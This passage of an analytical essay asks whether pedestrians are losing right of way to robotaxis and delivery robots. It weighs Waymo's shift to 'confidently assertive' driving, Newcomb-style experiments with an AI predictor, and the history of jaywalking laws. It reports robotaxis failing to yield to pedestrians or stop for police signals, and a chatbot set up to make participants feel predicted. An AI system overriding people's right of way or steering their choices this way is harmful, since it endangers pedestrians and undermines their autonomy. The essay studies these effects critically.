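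None of these figures separates out people who find it hard to move aside, and an average over all pedestrians could easily hide them. Cheon and Shin point out that, to pass smoothly, a robot often depends on people who notice it and can move quickly enough. They saw robots stall at pavement ramps, where someone on foot can step off the kerb instead but a wheelchair user may have no other way down. San Francisco residents have reported close calls between Waymos and wheelchair users (Maxwell, 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*). Nobody seems to have counted how often wheelchair users have to give way to either kind of machine.

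### Waymo's assertive turn

Waymo chose to make its cars take priority more often. Ludwick, the company's product director, told Bindley that it made them "confidently assertive" because passive cars cause disruption and because it needed assertive cars to expand in San Francisco, given how busy the city gets. Bindley described one car that set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. One frequent rider, who had avoided taking Waymos downtown because they weren't agile enough, now found that they manoeuvred at least as well as an Uber driver.

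According to Ludwick, Waymo was reacting to how readily its own cars yielded, which differs from the order of events in the erosion claim. Other road users may have helped bring about the change if they had been exploiting the cars' caution. Waymo also has a commercial reason to make its cars assertive, regardless of what pedestrians do, because passengers want to get where they are going.

It is unknown whether pedestrians yield more as a result. Fowler counted about three stops for every ten attempts in December 2024, before the change that Bindley reported. Fowler made only about 20 attempts, so the true stopping rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 50%. The count would still be a useful baseline if someone repeated the test at the same crosswalk, but nobody seems to have published a repeat.

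Complaints about Waymos are easier to find than figures for how often they yield. Maxwell summarises a CNN investigation that used government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and social media videos to document hundreds of incidents in which Waymos allegedly failed to yield to pedestrians, entered construction zones, obstructed emergency crews or drove into flooded streets. Waymo replied that these were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is fair, but it doesn't show how often the cars yield. Someone who waits at the kerb while a Waymo goes past is unlikely to file a complaint, and even less likely to once waiting has become a habit.

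Regulators have acted mainly on other problems. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after what the company called construction zone encounters on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving across the country (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). At the end of the month it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

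The hand signals bear most directly on who yields, since a car that drives off against an officer's signal takes a priority it doesn't have. But an officer directing traffic is not an ordinary pedestrian. Federal authorities have also investigated a collision with a child, reported in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have published how often Waymos yield at crosswalks.

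### Why crash rates don't measure who yields

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). In late 2025 the company gave Bindley a figure of 91% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse. Slashdot quoted an earlier figure from Fowler's article, 57% fewer police-reported crashes as of October 2024. The three figures cover different kinds of crash, so they don't form a trend.

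This record makes it hard to argue that Waymos are more dangerous overall than the drivers they replace, but it doesn't measure who goes first. A collision at a crossing generally means that neither side gave way in time. If pedestrians went first in 800 of 1,000 encounters on one street and in only 200 of 1,000 on another, both streets could still have no crashes. Crashes can even fall when pedestrians give way more often, because fewer of them step out in front of cars.

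A car can also crash while giving way. In Denver in August 2026, a human driver rear-ended a Waymo that, by the company's account, was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver for following too closely, according to *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026). *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that more than a dozen cars passed Fowler without stopping, but they hit nobody and so added nothing to the crash figures.

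Near misses might be more informative, but crash rates don't include them either. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, describes a Waymo narrowly missing a toddler in a crosswalk. According to Maxwell, a bill proposed by Arizona lawmakers would have required companies to report near misses to regulators, but it failed to advance. Even a complete list of near misses would leave out the most common case, in which a person sees the car coming and waits.

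### Nobody has observed the whole loop

No published study appears to have observed the whole loop, in which software forecasts yielding, engineers retrain it on people's responses, and people then yield more. The Seoul researchers saw people making room for robots but had no evidence that the robots' software learned from it. The horn may always have followed a fixed rule. Waymo retrains its software on its own driving, and its cars became more assertive, but there is no public measurement of how pedestrians behaved before and after, and the company made a decision in between. Pu and colleagues found a difference between two kinds of vehicle, not between earlier and later versions of the same software.

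The loop could be happening even though the evidence is missing. A company could have most of the records needed to detect it without publishing them, and a gradual change would be hard for pedestrians to notice.

The feedback may occur without retraining. An engineer who sees that honking clears the pavement has a reason to keep the horn, and perhaps to make the robot use it sooner. People's yielding would shape the robot's behaviour through the engineer's judgement, so a search of the training data would not reveal the influence.

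## Whether being predicted changes what people choose

In the cases described so far, people moved aside or waited in response to a machine's sound or movement, such as a robot honking or a car keeping its speed. People might also change their choices simply because they believe a machine has already predicted them, even if it hides the prediction and does nothing to push them. On a street, that belief could affect who yields before the car has done anything.

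### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard puzzle about this, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and a closed box, and may take both or only the closed one. The day before, a predictor with an excellent record forecast the player's choice. If it predicted that the player would take only the closed box ("one-boxing"), it put $1 million inside. If it predicted that the player would take both ("two-boxing"), it left the closed box empty.

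Causal reasoning favours taking both boxes, because the player's choice can't change whether the million is already there, and taking both pays $1,000 more in either case. Evidential reasoning favours taking only the closed box, because it treats the player's choice as evidence of what the predictor did. One-boxers nearly always find the million in the closed box, while two-boxers nearly always find it empty. According to *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, causal decision theorists agree that it would be good news to learn that one had one-boxed, but deny that this is a reason to one-box.

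Evidential reasoning favours one-boxing even when the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If the predictor's accuracy is p, the prize is L and the sure reward is S, one-boxing is worth pL on average and two-boxing is worth S + (1 − p)L. One-boxing is therefore better when p is above (L + S)/(2L), which is 50.05% for a $1 million prize and a $1,000 sure reward.

In a survey by Bourget and Chalmers, about 31% of philosophers favoured one box and 40% favoured two. Other people have mostly favoured one, including 483 of the 652 readers who wrote to Scientific American about the puzzle in 1974. In 1992 Shafir and Tversky made the predictor a computer program, and 65% of their 40 participants one-boxed. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two newer studies. In the first, most people one-boxed. The second did more to rule out the idea that a choice could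 alter the earlier prediction, and most people two-boxed. Some one-boxers may therefore never have accepted that the contents of the box were fixed. The same could be true in experiments with an AI predictor.

### Giving up a sure dollar

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran a version of Newcomb's problem with real money. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both boxes. Participants knew that the contents were already fixed, but not what the AI had predicted or how accurate it was. No AI was actually making predictions, and in the first study the software used "only Box B" as the prediction every time.

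Across four studies, 1,305 people took part. The first three compared the AI with a random device, or with no prediction at all:

| Share giving up the extra reward | Random device or no prediction | AI predictor | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (200 people, real money) | 26.0% | 41.0% | not tested |
| Study 2 (601 people, real money) | 15.3% | 45.0% without a chat, 42.0% with one | not tested |
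| Study 3 (303 people, invented situations) | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

In Study 1, people in the AI group saw a robot whose eyes followed their cursor, and the others saw a picture of a spinning wheel. In Study 2, some of the AI group first talked with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot was instructed to make people feel understood and predicted, and over eight exchanges it asked about things like a recent purchase, luck and regret. In the last exchange, it described their personality and told them it knew what they would do next. The label "AI" was enough to change people's choices, and the conversation made no measurable difference.

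Across the two studies, the AI predictor multiplied the odds of one-boxing (the share who one-boxed divided by the share who didn't) by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Naito and Shirado estimate that this one-boxing reduced overall earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%. The range depends on what the AI predicts for the 42.9% of people who one-boxed when facing it. If it always predicts two-boxing, they get nothing instead of $1, so overall earnings fall by 42.9%. If it always predicts one-boxing, they get $3 instead of $4, a loss of a quarter, so overall earnings fall by 10.7%.

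Study 3 used invented situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer someone a job, based on a prediction of whether that person will go to interviews elsewhere. The person must then accept or decline an interview with another company. A human expert's prediction had a somewhat larger effect than an AI's (odds ratio 1.67, p = 0.032), so the effect isn't specific to AI. Human drivers, too, have always tried to guess whether pedestrians will step out.

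Participants may also have had other motives for their choices in these stories. One declined the interview so as not to "jeopardize" the first company's offer, although the story said that the decision was final. In real life, such caution might be sensible, because a company could go back on a decision it had called final.

### Too little faith to justify the choice

With a $3 prize and a sure $1, evidential reasoning favours one-boxing only if the AI's accuracy exceeds (3 + 1)/6, or two thirds. The average participant in Study 2 thought the AI would be right about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, the expected payoff under evidential reasoning is $1.86 for one-boxing and $2.14 for two-boxing. Causal reasoning favours two-boxing whatever the accuracy. The average participant therefore had no good reason to one-box on either view, yet more than 40% of participants did.

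One-boxers didn't report significantly more faith in the AI's accuracy than two-boxers, either with the chatbot conversation (p = 0.634) or without it (p = 0.080). A clear difference would be expected if the average hid a minority who thought the AI was very accurate. Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in whether they treat their own choice as evidence. Their best-fitting model mixes causal and evidential reasoning. It gives an 82.6% probability that the AI shifted people towards evidential reasoning, but they say this isn't decisive.

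The mixed model, which combines beliefs about accuracy with two styles of reasoning, also explains only part of the difference in one-boxing between the AI groups and the random groups. On the main measure of fit, where lower is better, it scores 713, compared with 830 for random guessing. A model that gave the AI groups one fixed rate of one-boxing and the random groups another would score about 670.

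Some people seem to have misread the task. With a random device, neither kind of reasoning supports one-boxing, but between 15% and 26% of people did it. Others tried to outwit the AI. One participant expected it to predict the option with the guaranteed $1, and so took only Box B. If the AI did predict that, Box B was empty and the participant got nothing instead of $1. Everyone had passed a comprehension check, but it evidently didn't detect this mistake. People may be more tempted to outguess an AI than a random device, which would increase one-boxing even without any faith in the AI's authority.

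The rule can also sound like an instruction, because telling people that Box B holds $3 if the AI predicts one-boxing is close to telling them to one-box to earn $3. One participant in Study 3 described turning down a free data coupon as "the requirement" for getting a discount. Appetite for risk may matter too, since one-boxing is the only choice that can leave someone with nothing, and people who liked risk one-boxed more often (p = 0.003). People who knew more about AI also one-boxed more often (p = 0.011), which is evidence against ignorance of AI as the explanation, but not against confusion about the boxes. Both links come from exploratory comparisons across many traits, so they need to be tested again in new studies.

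It is also odd that people thought the AI would beat chance when they had no information about its record. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) found that people who found AI predictions about themselves believable also tended to believe predictions based on astrology or personality. Part of the 62% may therefore come from a general readiness to believe predictions about oneself.

### An empty box and a rising score

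Study 4 repeated the choice five times with 201 new participants, who saw the AI's prediction and the result after every round. The AI always predicted one-boxing for 100 of them, so their Box B always held $3. It always predicted two-boxing for the other 101, so their Box B was always empty. About half of each group one-boxed at first. That share barely changed in the group predicted to one-box, but fell to 30.6% in the group predicted to two-box. Across both groups, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado interpret this as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

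A simpler explanation is that people learned Box B was empty. Those who took it alone got nothing, and those who took both boxes got $1. They would have learned the same thing if the box had been empty for no stated reason. Biggs's test for a self-fulfilling prophecy is to change only the belief and see whether the outcome changes. Here the prediction and the contents of the box always changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

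One-boxing didn't rise in the group whose AI predicted it, though it should have if predictions drew people towards the predicted choice. Learning from payoffs doesn't fully explain that group's behavior either, since its members could have earned $4 instead of $3 by taking both boxes. Perhaps a reliable $3 gave them little reason to experiment.

People's beliefs about the AI also favour the simpler reading. Naito and Shirado report that its perceived accuracy stayed at about 57.6% on average. In their regression, however, perceived accuracy rose by about one point per round where the AI always predicted two-boxing, and fell by about 1.3 points per round where it always predicted one-boxing. One-boxing fell in the group whose confidence in the AI was growing. We would expect this if people were learning from an empty box, whereas evidential reasoning makes one-boxing more attractive as confidence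 in the predictor grows.

A random device that happened to leave the box empty five times would have been a useful comparison. Naito and Shirado left it out because a random device can't convey a consistent expectation about people without deceiving them. They could still have included a comparison in which an undisclosed fixed rule filled the box and prediction was never mentioned.

In a looser sense, the forecast did make itself come true, because it led to the box being empty, and people learned from the empty box to take both. A car's forecast that people will wait could work the same way, if it keeps the car moving until they learn to wait. Study 4 is therefore decent evidence that people adapt to a forecast's consequences for them, but weak evidence that they adapt to being predicted.

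The 30.6% who one-boxed in the last round are harder to explain, because Box B had already been empty four times. Naito and Shirado compare them with the 15.3% who one-boxed with the random generator in Study 2 (p = 0.003), and conclude that the AI's influence persisted despite its repeated failures. But people in Study 2 chose only once, and the random group in Study 1 one-boxed 26% of the time. With samples of about 100, the gap between 26% and 30.6% could easily be chance, although Study 1 also looked different on screen.

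Not everyone in the 30.6% had watched the AI fail repeatedly. Anyone who had taken both boxes in an earlier round had seen it predict that round correctly. Persisting also cost little, because the bonus depended on average earnings over the five rounds, so giving up $1 in one round reduced it by only 20 cents. Some people may have hoped their choices would train the AI to start filling the box, much as some users try to steer what a recommender system shows them.

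### Acting differently because a machine is learning

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested whether people change their behaviour when they think an AI will learn from it. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half from an AI and half from people. Some were told that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session.

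In the first experiment, with 213 people in the analysis, those training the AI rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group did (p = 0.01). The second experiment added a group whose answers would train an AI that only other people would face. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group (p < 0.001), and about as many as people training an AI they would face themselves, so personal gain doesn't seem to be the main motive.

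Rejecting unfair offers cost participants little. The experimenters paid 5% of the earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. Unlike the control group, the training groups also saw a picture of a webcam in every round to remind them that the AI was learning. Feeling watched could have led people to reject unfair offers even if they had no wish to teach the AI anything.

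*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people who had trained an AI played again after hearing that their answers would no longer train it. They kept up their changed behaviour, which Treiman and colleagues describe as having become habitual. This is some of the most direct evidence that behaviour people adopt because of a machine can outlast the reason for it. But they were playing the same game again, and may have just repeated their earlier answers. Kool was also cautious about their motives, suggesting in Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) that participants "could just be taking the easy way out" by following their natural dislike of unfair offers.

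A follow-up supports his caution. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), the AI learned from participants how to respond to proposals they would make later. Accepting unfair offers would have earned participants more immediately and taught the AI to accept such offers from them. They rejected the offers anyway, so they don't seem to have worked out what their behaviour would teach the AI.

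People in these experiments also got into the habit of rejecting poor deals more often, which is the opposite of deference. Pedestrians who knew that a fleet was learning from them might also insist on their right of way. But a pedestrian who tries to teach a car to stop risks injury, rather than the 0.6 cents at stake in the experiments, and has only a tiny influence on a model trained on millions of miles of driving.

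### When people learn the forecast

Telling people what a machine has predicted about them can have a clearer effect. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) studied 566 people playing the borrower in an investment game. An investor can keep 10 units of money or send them to the borrower, who then receives 30 and may return any amount. A machine-learning model predicted from survey answers whether each borrower would return more than 10.

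Without any prediction, borrowers returned 12.15 units on average. When they knew that the investor had seen a prediction that they would return more than 10, they returned 13.45. When the investor had seen a prediction that they would return 10 or less and had invested anyway, they returned 9.13. In other groups, borrowers learned the prediction but knew that the investor had not seen it. They returned 13.22 after a favourable prediction and 10.45 after an unfavourable one, though neither figure differed significantly from 12.15 at the 5% level.

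Bauer and Gill think a prediction gives people a starting point for judging what others expect of them. When the investor had seen an unfavourable prediction, borrowers believed the investor expected only 5.79 units back, compared with 12.56 when there was no prediction. A prediction can also give people an excuse. An investor who ignores a bad prediction may well be showing trust and hoping for more, but borrowers chose the interpretation that let them keep the money.

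The effect came mainly from mistaken predictions. People whose survey answers marked them as inclined to repay returned 9.49 units instead of 13.73 after an unfavourable prediction. People who seemed less inclined to repay returned 12.46 instead of 9.41 after a favourable one. Disclosure therefore made the model look more accurate by changing what misjudged people returned. Its accuracy was 19.4% higher than without disclosure. However, borrowers stated what they would return under each prediction before learning which applied to them, and seeing the two side by side may have encouraged them to give different answers.

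### From boxes to crossings

The Newcomb experiments don't quite test a silent forecast, because people knew that the AI had made a prediction and that their money depended on it, even though they didn't know what it had predicted. A pedestrian who has never thought about a car's forecasts can't reason about them. Naito and Shirado attribute the effect to the "mere presence" of AI predictions, but they had no group for whom an AI made a prediction that had no consequences.

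A pedestrian can also see whether a car is slowing, and the car can still brake if its forecast turns out to be wrong. In the experiment, Box B was closed and nothing could change its contents, so participants had to guess what the AI had done. For pedestrians, what they see the car doing probably matters much more than any theory about what the software expects.

No one benefited when a participant gave up the dollar, either. At a crossing, yielding lets the other side go first, so courtesy and resentment matter, as does people's willingness to exploit a machine, which Karpus and colleagues found. Bauer and Gill's game is closer to a crossing in this respect, because borrowers who kept more left the investor with less. If a car displayed a message predicting that people would wait, some might think waiting was the proper thing to do. But the borrowers were dividing a few dollars, and no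 one was in danger.

Evidential reasoning could even make people bolder around cars. In the earlier game of Chicken, a pedestrian loses 5 seconds by waiting and the equivalent of 100 seconds in a crash. Someone who reasons evidentially treats stepping out as a sign that the car has predicted it and will yield. They would therefore step out if they thought the car was right more than 95% of the time, which leads to Brams's paradox, in which the better predictor loses. At the 62% accuracy that people attributed to the AI in Study 2, they would lose an average of 38 seconds by stepping out, so they would wait. But more confidence in the car's predictions would make them less inclined to yield.

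Soni and Fox's experiment in Lincoln could be adapted to test directly whether being predicted changes what people choose. The vehicle would follow the same rules with every subject, but the researchers would tell only half of them beforehand that it had predicted whether they would yield. Any difference in how often the two groups yielded would then come from the belief that they had been predicted.

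## When a change in who yields is a lasting loss

People may give way to machines out of fear, courtesy or a belief that the machine has already predicted them. None of this is a loss in itself. To show erosion, one has to show three things:

1. **Shrinkage.** People go first less often than at a stated baseline, or the norm that supported their going first has weakened.
2. **Persistence.** The change would outlast the machine, or has spread to the way people treat each other.
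3. **Lack of choice.** The people affected didn't choose the change.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a change counts as a loss before anyone looks at the evidence. Fowler lost his priority in most of his attempts to cross if the baseline is the law as he understood it, but he may have lost nothing if it is how human drivers treated people at the same crosswalk.

A change in who yields is a lasting loss only if it would persist after the cars were reprogrammed, as well as after they were removed. If people stop waiting soon after the cars start to stop for them, they had only adjusted to how the cars drove. The distinction matters because a company could give people back their priority with a software update, but nobody can change a norm that way. This applies even if a fleet that makes people wait stays on the road for 30 years, although people who waited for it every day would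 surely have lost something. A lasting loss may also be hard to see while the machine is in use. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) describes people who let a robot make their decisions and may suddenly lose ability or confidence when it is withdrawn. Until then, their dependence tends to count as a success on measures such as task efficiency.

Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, distinguish behaviour that carries over after an encounter from a stable social norm, which also needs shared expectations and reinforcement. Most of the evidence is about carryover. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, use the term "norm leakage" for habits that people pick up with AI and then bring to each other. They cite an experiment by Harrell and Traeger with 4,171 participants, in which people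 cooperated less with humans after meeting uncooperative bots. It is unclear how long such effects last, and they may not depend on the partner being a machine. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), three people played a cooperation game with a programmed agent. The group's behaviour predicted cooperation, but labelling the agent as AI did not.

Lack of choice is the hardest of the three to judge. A pedestrian who waits for an oncoming car chooses to wait, but didn't choose a street where cars keep going.

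### A tram, a forklift and a delivery robot

| | Has priority shrunk? | Would the change persist? | Was it unchosen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A pedestrian waits for a tram** | Yes, compared with a street without trams; no, compared with last year | Probably not: people would walk across disused tracks | Partly: a city usually decides in public to build a tramway |
| **A worker steps around a forklift** | Yes, compared with a warehouse without forklifts | Probably not, unless the habit spreads | Unclear: the worker took the job but may have had no say over the rules |
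| **A crowd parts for a delivery robot** | Unknown: nobody counted before the robots came | Unknown: nobody has taken the robots away and watched | Largely: nobody seems to have asked the pedestrians |

Yielding to the tram or the forklift probably doesn't count as erosion, because people do it only when the machine is there. But the habit could spread to dealings between people. Suppose two workers used to take turns at a narrow doorway, and one of them, after months of jumping aside for forklifts, now also jumps aside for the other's trolley.

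The delivery robot is the least settled case. Expecting people to yield to it also seems harder to justify than expecting them to yield to a tram, which can't steer and needs a long distance to stop. The robots in Seoul could go around boxes and a dog, so people didn't have to be the ones to move. That matters for whether the robots should go first, but it doesn't show that people have lost anything lasting.

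### Two drivers and a steering aid

*Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) is the most direct test of whether a change in who yields persists. In the experiments, 150 pairs of people recruited online drove small robot cars towards each other along a single-lane road. Each pair played ten rounds. A driver's payment for each round started at $1.50 and fell steadily to nothing over 30 seconds, and a driver who crashed earned nothing. Swerving off the road avoided a crash but cut the car's speed by 75%.

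An unobstructed trip is worth *b*, and swerving causes a smaller loss, *c*. Some cars had automatic steering, which swerved at the last moment if the driver didn't, causing a loss of *c\**.

| Your payoff | The other driver goes straight | The other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **You go straight, manual steering** | 0 | *b* |
| **You go straight, automatic steering** | *b − c\** | *b* |
| **You swerve** | *b − c* | *b − c* |

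With manual steering, this is Chicken. With automatic steering, when both drivers go straight, each gets a payoff of *b − c\** instead of zero. If *c\** is no larger than *c*, going straight is never worse than swerving, whatever the other driver does, so neither driver has a reason to give way.

Shirado and colleagues call this new game a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does best by being selfish but both would gain from cooperating. The table alone doesn't show that, because drivers earn at least as much when both go straight as when both swerve. The dilemma appears over several rounds, when drivers can take turns swerving and earn *b − c/2* on average. If they rely on the steering aid instead, they earn *b − c\**, so taking turns is better only if *c\** is more than half of *c*. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 4, drivers earn 8 by taking turns. They earn 7 by relying on the aid if *c\**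 is 3, but 9 if *c\** is 1.

The main experiment used 120 pairs, 15 in each of eight conditions. Half the pairs could send each other two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

| Type of car | One driver gave way (no messages) | Pairs took turns (no messages) | Pairs took turns (with messages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |

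Automatic braking stopped each car once, at a fixed distance from the other, and left the drivers to work out who would move. Automatic steering decided this for them. They drove faster, let the car swerve, and sent a message in only 15.3% of rounds, compared with 42.3% with manual steering. The other car had often gone past before its driver could receive the message.

Payoffs may not explain all of this. In a condition that combined both aids, the automatic swerve cost more than a manual one, so drivers could have earned the most by taking turns. Without messages, one driver still gave way about as often as with braking alone, but pairs took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, with or without messages. Shirado and colleagues suggest that the aid also weakened people's sense of having a shared problem. That seems plausible, although the aid also made the shared problem smaller by preventing head-on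 crashes.

The other 30 pairs had automatic steering for only half of their rounds. Drivers who gained it after round five quickly stopped giving way, but those who lost it after round five did not measurably start giving way again (p = 0.826). Both drivers were human throughout, so this is some evidence that the change persists between people. But only 15 pairs lost the aid, and they played only five more rounds, so the experiment could easily have missed a slow or partial recovery. They also kept the same partner. Two people who have settled on a way to pass each other might stick to it even if automatic steering had played no part, so it would be useful to see how they treated a stranger.

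It is also debatable whether the drivers lost anything. With automatic steering, they finished 2.5 seconds sooner, earned 12.5 cents more per round and crashed less. They earned more than even the manual drivers who took turns, as expected from the payoffs if the automatic swerve cost little enough. Among pairs with messages, manual drivers earned 55.8 cents per round and those with automatic steering earned 65.4. Shirado and colleagues call the difference a 14.7% "surcharge" that manual drivers paid for the chance to reciprocate. But the researchers had assigned them to manual cars, so this doesn't show that anyone would choose to pay it.

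*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) compared robot cars with virtual ones, using 120 pairs. Again, no pair with automatic steering took turns in either setting. The result seems robust for this game, but the game is very different from a crosswalk. The robot cars in the 2023 experiment were 6.5 centimetres long, and nobody could get hurt. Both drivers had the same equipment, unlike a driver and a pedestrian. The steering aid also reacted to nearby obstacles without predicting what people would do. The experiments therefore show that a machine can displace a habit of give and take, but not that its forecasts can.

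### How pedestrians lost the street

Pedestrians have already lost priority to one new machine, the car, and for much longer than five rounds. According to the historian Peter Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, people in American cities before 1920 crossed wherever they liked, walked in the road and let their children play there, and law and custom mostly supported them. In 1913, a Chicago judge ruled that the streets belonged to the city and not to "the automobilists".

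People's habits changed before their opinion of the car did. Norton (2007), in *Street Rivals*, writes that people learned out of fear to keep away from traffic and taught their children to look both ways, while still regarding the car as the intruder. Traffic probably killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, and about three-quarters of those who died in cities were pedestrians. Many people wanted to restrict cars. In Cincinnati in 1923, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for devices that would cut off a car's engine at 25 miles per hour.

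Voters rejected the plan after a well-funded campaign against it, but the proposal had alarmed the car makers, dealers and motor clubs, who called themselves "motordom". They set out to change what people thought streets were for. One of their tools was the word "jaywalker", from "jay", an insult for a country bumpkin. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people that they were jaywalking. At a safety parade in New York, a Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker. In Detroit in 1925, 1,300 schoolchildren watched a student jury convict a twelve-year-old of jaywalking and sentence him to a week of washing blackboards.

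Motordom also influenced the accident data. A manufacturers' association gave newspapers blank forms for reporting accidents, then used the completed forms to draw its own conclusions about who was to blame. An industry leader had announced before any forms came back that most accidents were the pedestrian's fault. By November 1924, a New York traffic magistrate was complaining that it had become fashionable to blame 70 to 90% of accidents on jaywalking.

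The law came last, and worked best where publicity had already prepared people for it. In January 1925, Los Angeles introduced a traffic code that became a model for other cities. Pedestrians downtown had to use crosswalks and obey signals. At first the police mostly blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, so that bystanders would laugh. Where there was no signal, a pedestrian could legally stop traffic by raising a hand, but the Los Angeles Times reported that nobody used this right because "no pedestrian believed" the cars would stop. The cars went first, and the paper reported that "nobody was hurt".

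This case meets the tests for both shrinkage and persistence. It meets the second even though the cars never left, because the change spread to how people judged each other. An American dictionary included "jaywalker" in 1924, and by 1930 most people agreed, "readily or grudgingly", that streets were mainly for motor vehicles. New York City did not repeal its jaywalking law until 2025. The new rule let people cross almost anywhere without a penalty but left the right of way with other traffic, according to The New York Sun's *New York City Formally Gives Jaywalkers the Green Light*. A spokesperson for the mayor told ABC News in *Crossing against the light?* that pedestrians could also still be liable in a civil case.

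Whether people chose the change is less clear. The voters of Cincinnati rejected the speed limiters, the elected council of Los Angeles passed the traffic code, and many people wanted cars. Norton nevertheless denies that the change was the choice of a democratic majority or the product of a free market. The best case for his view is that one side had far more money and had helped to decide how newspapers counted the dead. But this also limits what the history can show about forecasts, because pedestrians lost the street to an organised campaign as well as to cars, and no software learned from their retreat.

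### Whether the loss is worth it

A lasting loss of priority can still be worthwhile. If a tram with 60 passengers stops for five seconds, they lose 300 seconds between them, far more than one pedestrian would lose by waiting. The case for making the pedestrian wait is weaker for a driverless taxi with one passenger, because five seconds matter about as much to the rider as to the pedestrian, and weaker still for an empty taxi. A settled order of priority does save some time, whoever goes first.

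Safety is the stronger argument. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and automatic steering reduced crashes in Shirado's experimental game. Automatic braking preserved turn-taking, the fairer arrangement, but it slowed people down and did not significantly reduce crashes. However, a street can be safer partly because people have given up their right to cross, as in Los Angeles.

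Machines might share priority more fairly than people do. In human traffic, bold people tend to go first, and a cautious person can wait a long time. A car that always yielded to a waiting person after a set number of vehicles had passed would treat timid and bold people alike, and its compliance would be easy to check. But engineers would have to choose that rule deliberately.

Lost priority can also harm some groups more than others, and not only wheelchair users. *Jaywalking in California* (Santos, Lutzker and Griswold, 2026) reports that Black pedestrians in the state die at several times the rate of white pedestrians, and that poorer neighbourhoods also suffer disproportionately. The likely reasons include wide roads with few crosswalks, which encourage people to cross between junctions. Enforcement was also unequal in New York City, where 93% of the people given a jaywalking summons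 in 2024 were Black or Hispanic, according to the City Council's *Decriminalizing Everyday Behavior*, though there were only 867 summonses. These disparities have many causes besides the loss of priority, but they show who can be harmed when a city treats walking in the road as an offence.

Lack of consent is not a strong objection to a change in who yields. Nobody voted for the old custom of walking in the road either, and if every unchosen change were wrong, no custom could rightly change. It seems more important that the people who lose out can object and have a realistic chance of reversing the change. A pedestrian can complain to a city about a tramway before it opens, but it is harder to object to a gradual change in how a fleet drives.

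### What people want to want

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose a way to tell welcome changes in preference from unwelcome ones. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish they liked them. If a recommender system gets the person who dislikes mushrooms to enjoy them, that person would welcome the change. Ashton and Franklin argue that studying what caused a change can't show whether it was welcome, so someone has to find out which preferences the person wanted to have.

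People also have preferences about how they change. They may be glad to change their minds by learning something, but object if a company changes their minds for its own purposes. Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest that a recommender system could explain how an item is likely to affect a user's preferences and ask for consent before showing it, a little like the age ratings and content warnings on films. Penalising the system for every shift it causes, by contrast, would also block the changes people want.

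On a street, the proposal would mean asking people whether they want the habit of waiting for machines and whether they accept how they acquired it. Two people may wait equally often, one glad to have become more patient and the other resentful, and a count of who yields would not show the difference.

The idea only partly fits yielding. The cars changed what Fowler could safely do, but he never stopped wanting to cross, and we can tell that he objected without asking about his meta-preferences. A car also can't get consent at every kerb, and one person's consent isn't enough, because a norm of waiting affects everyone on the street. A survey or a public vote could replace individual consent, but a majority who can easily step aside might outvote the few who can't.

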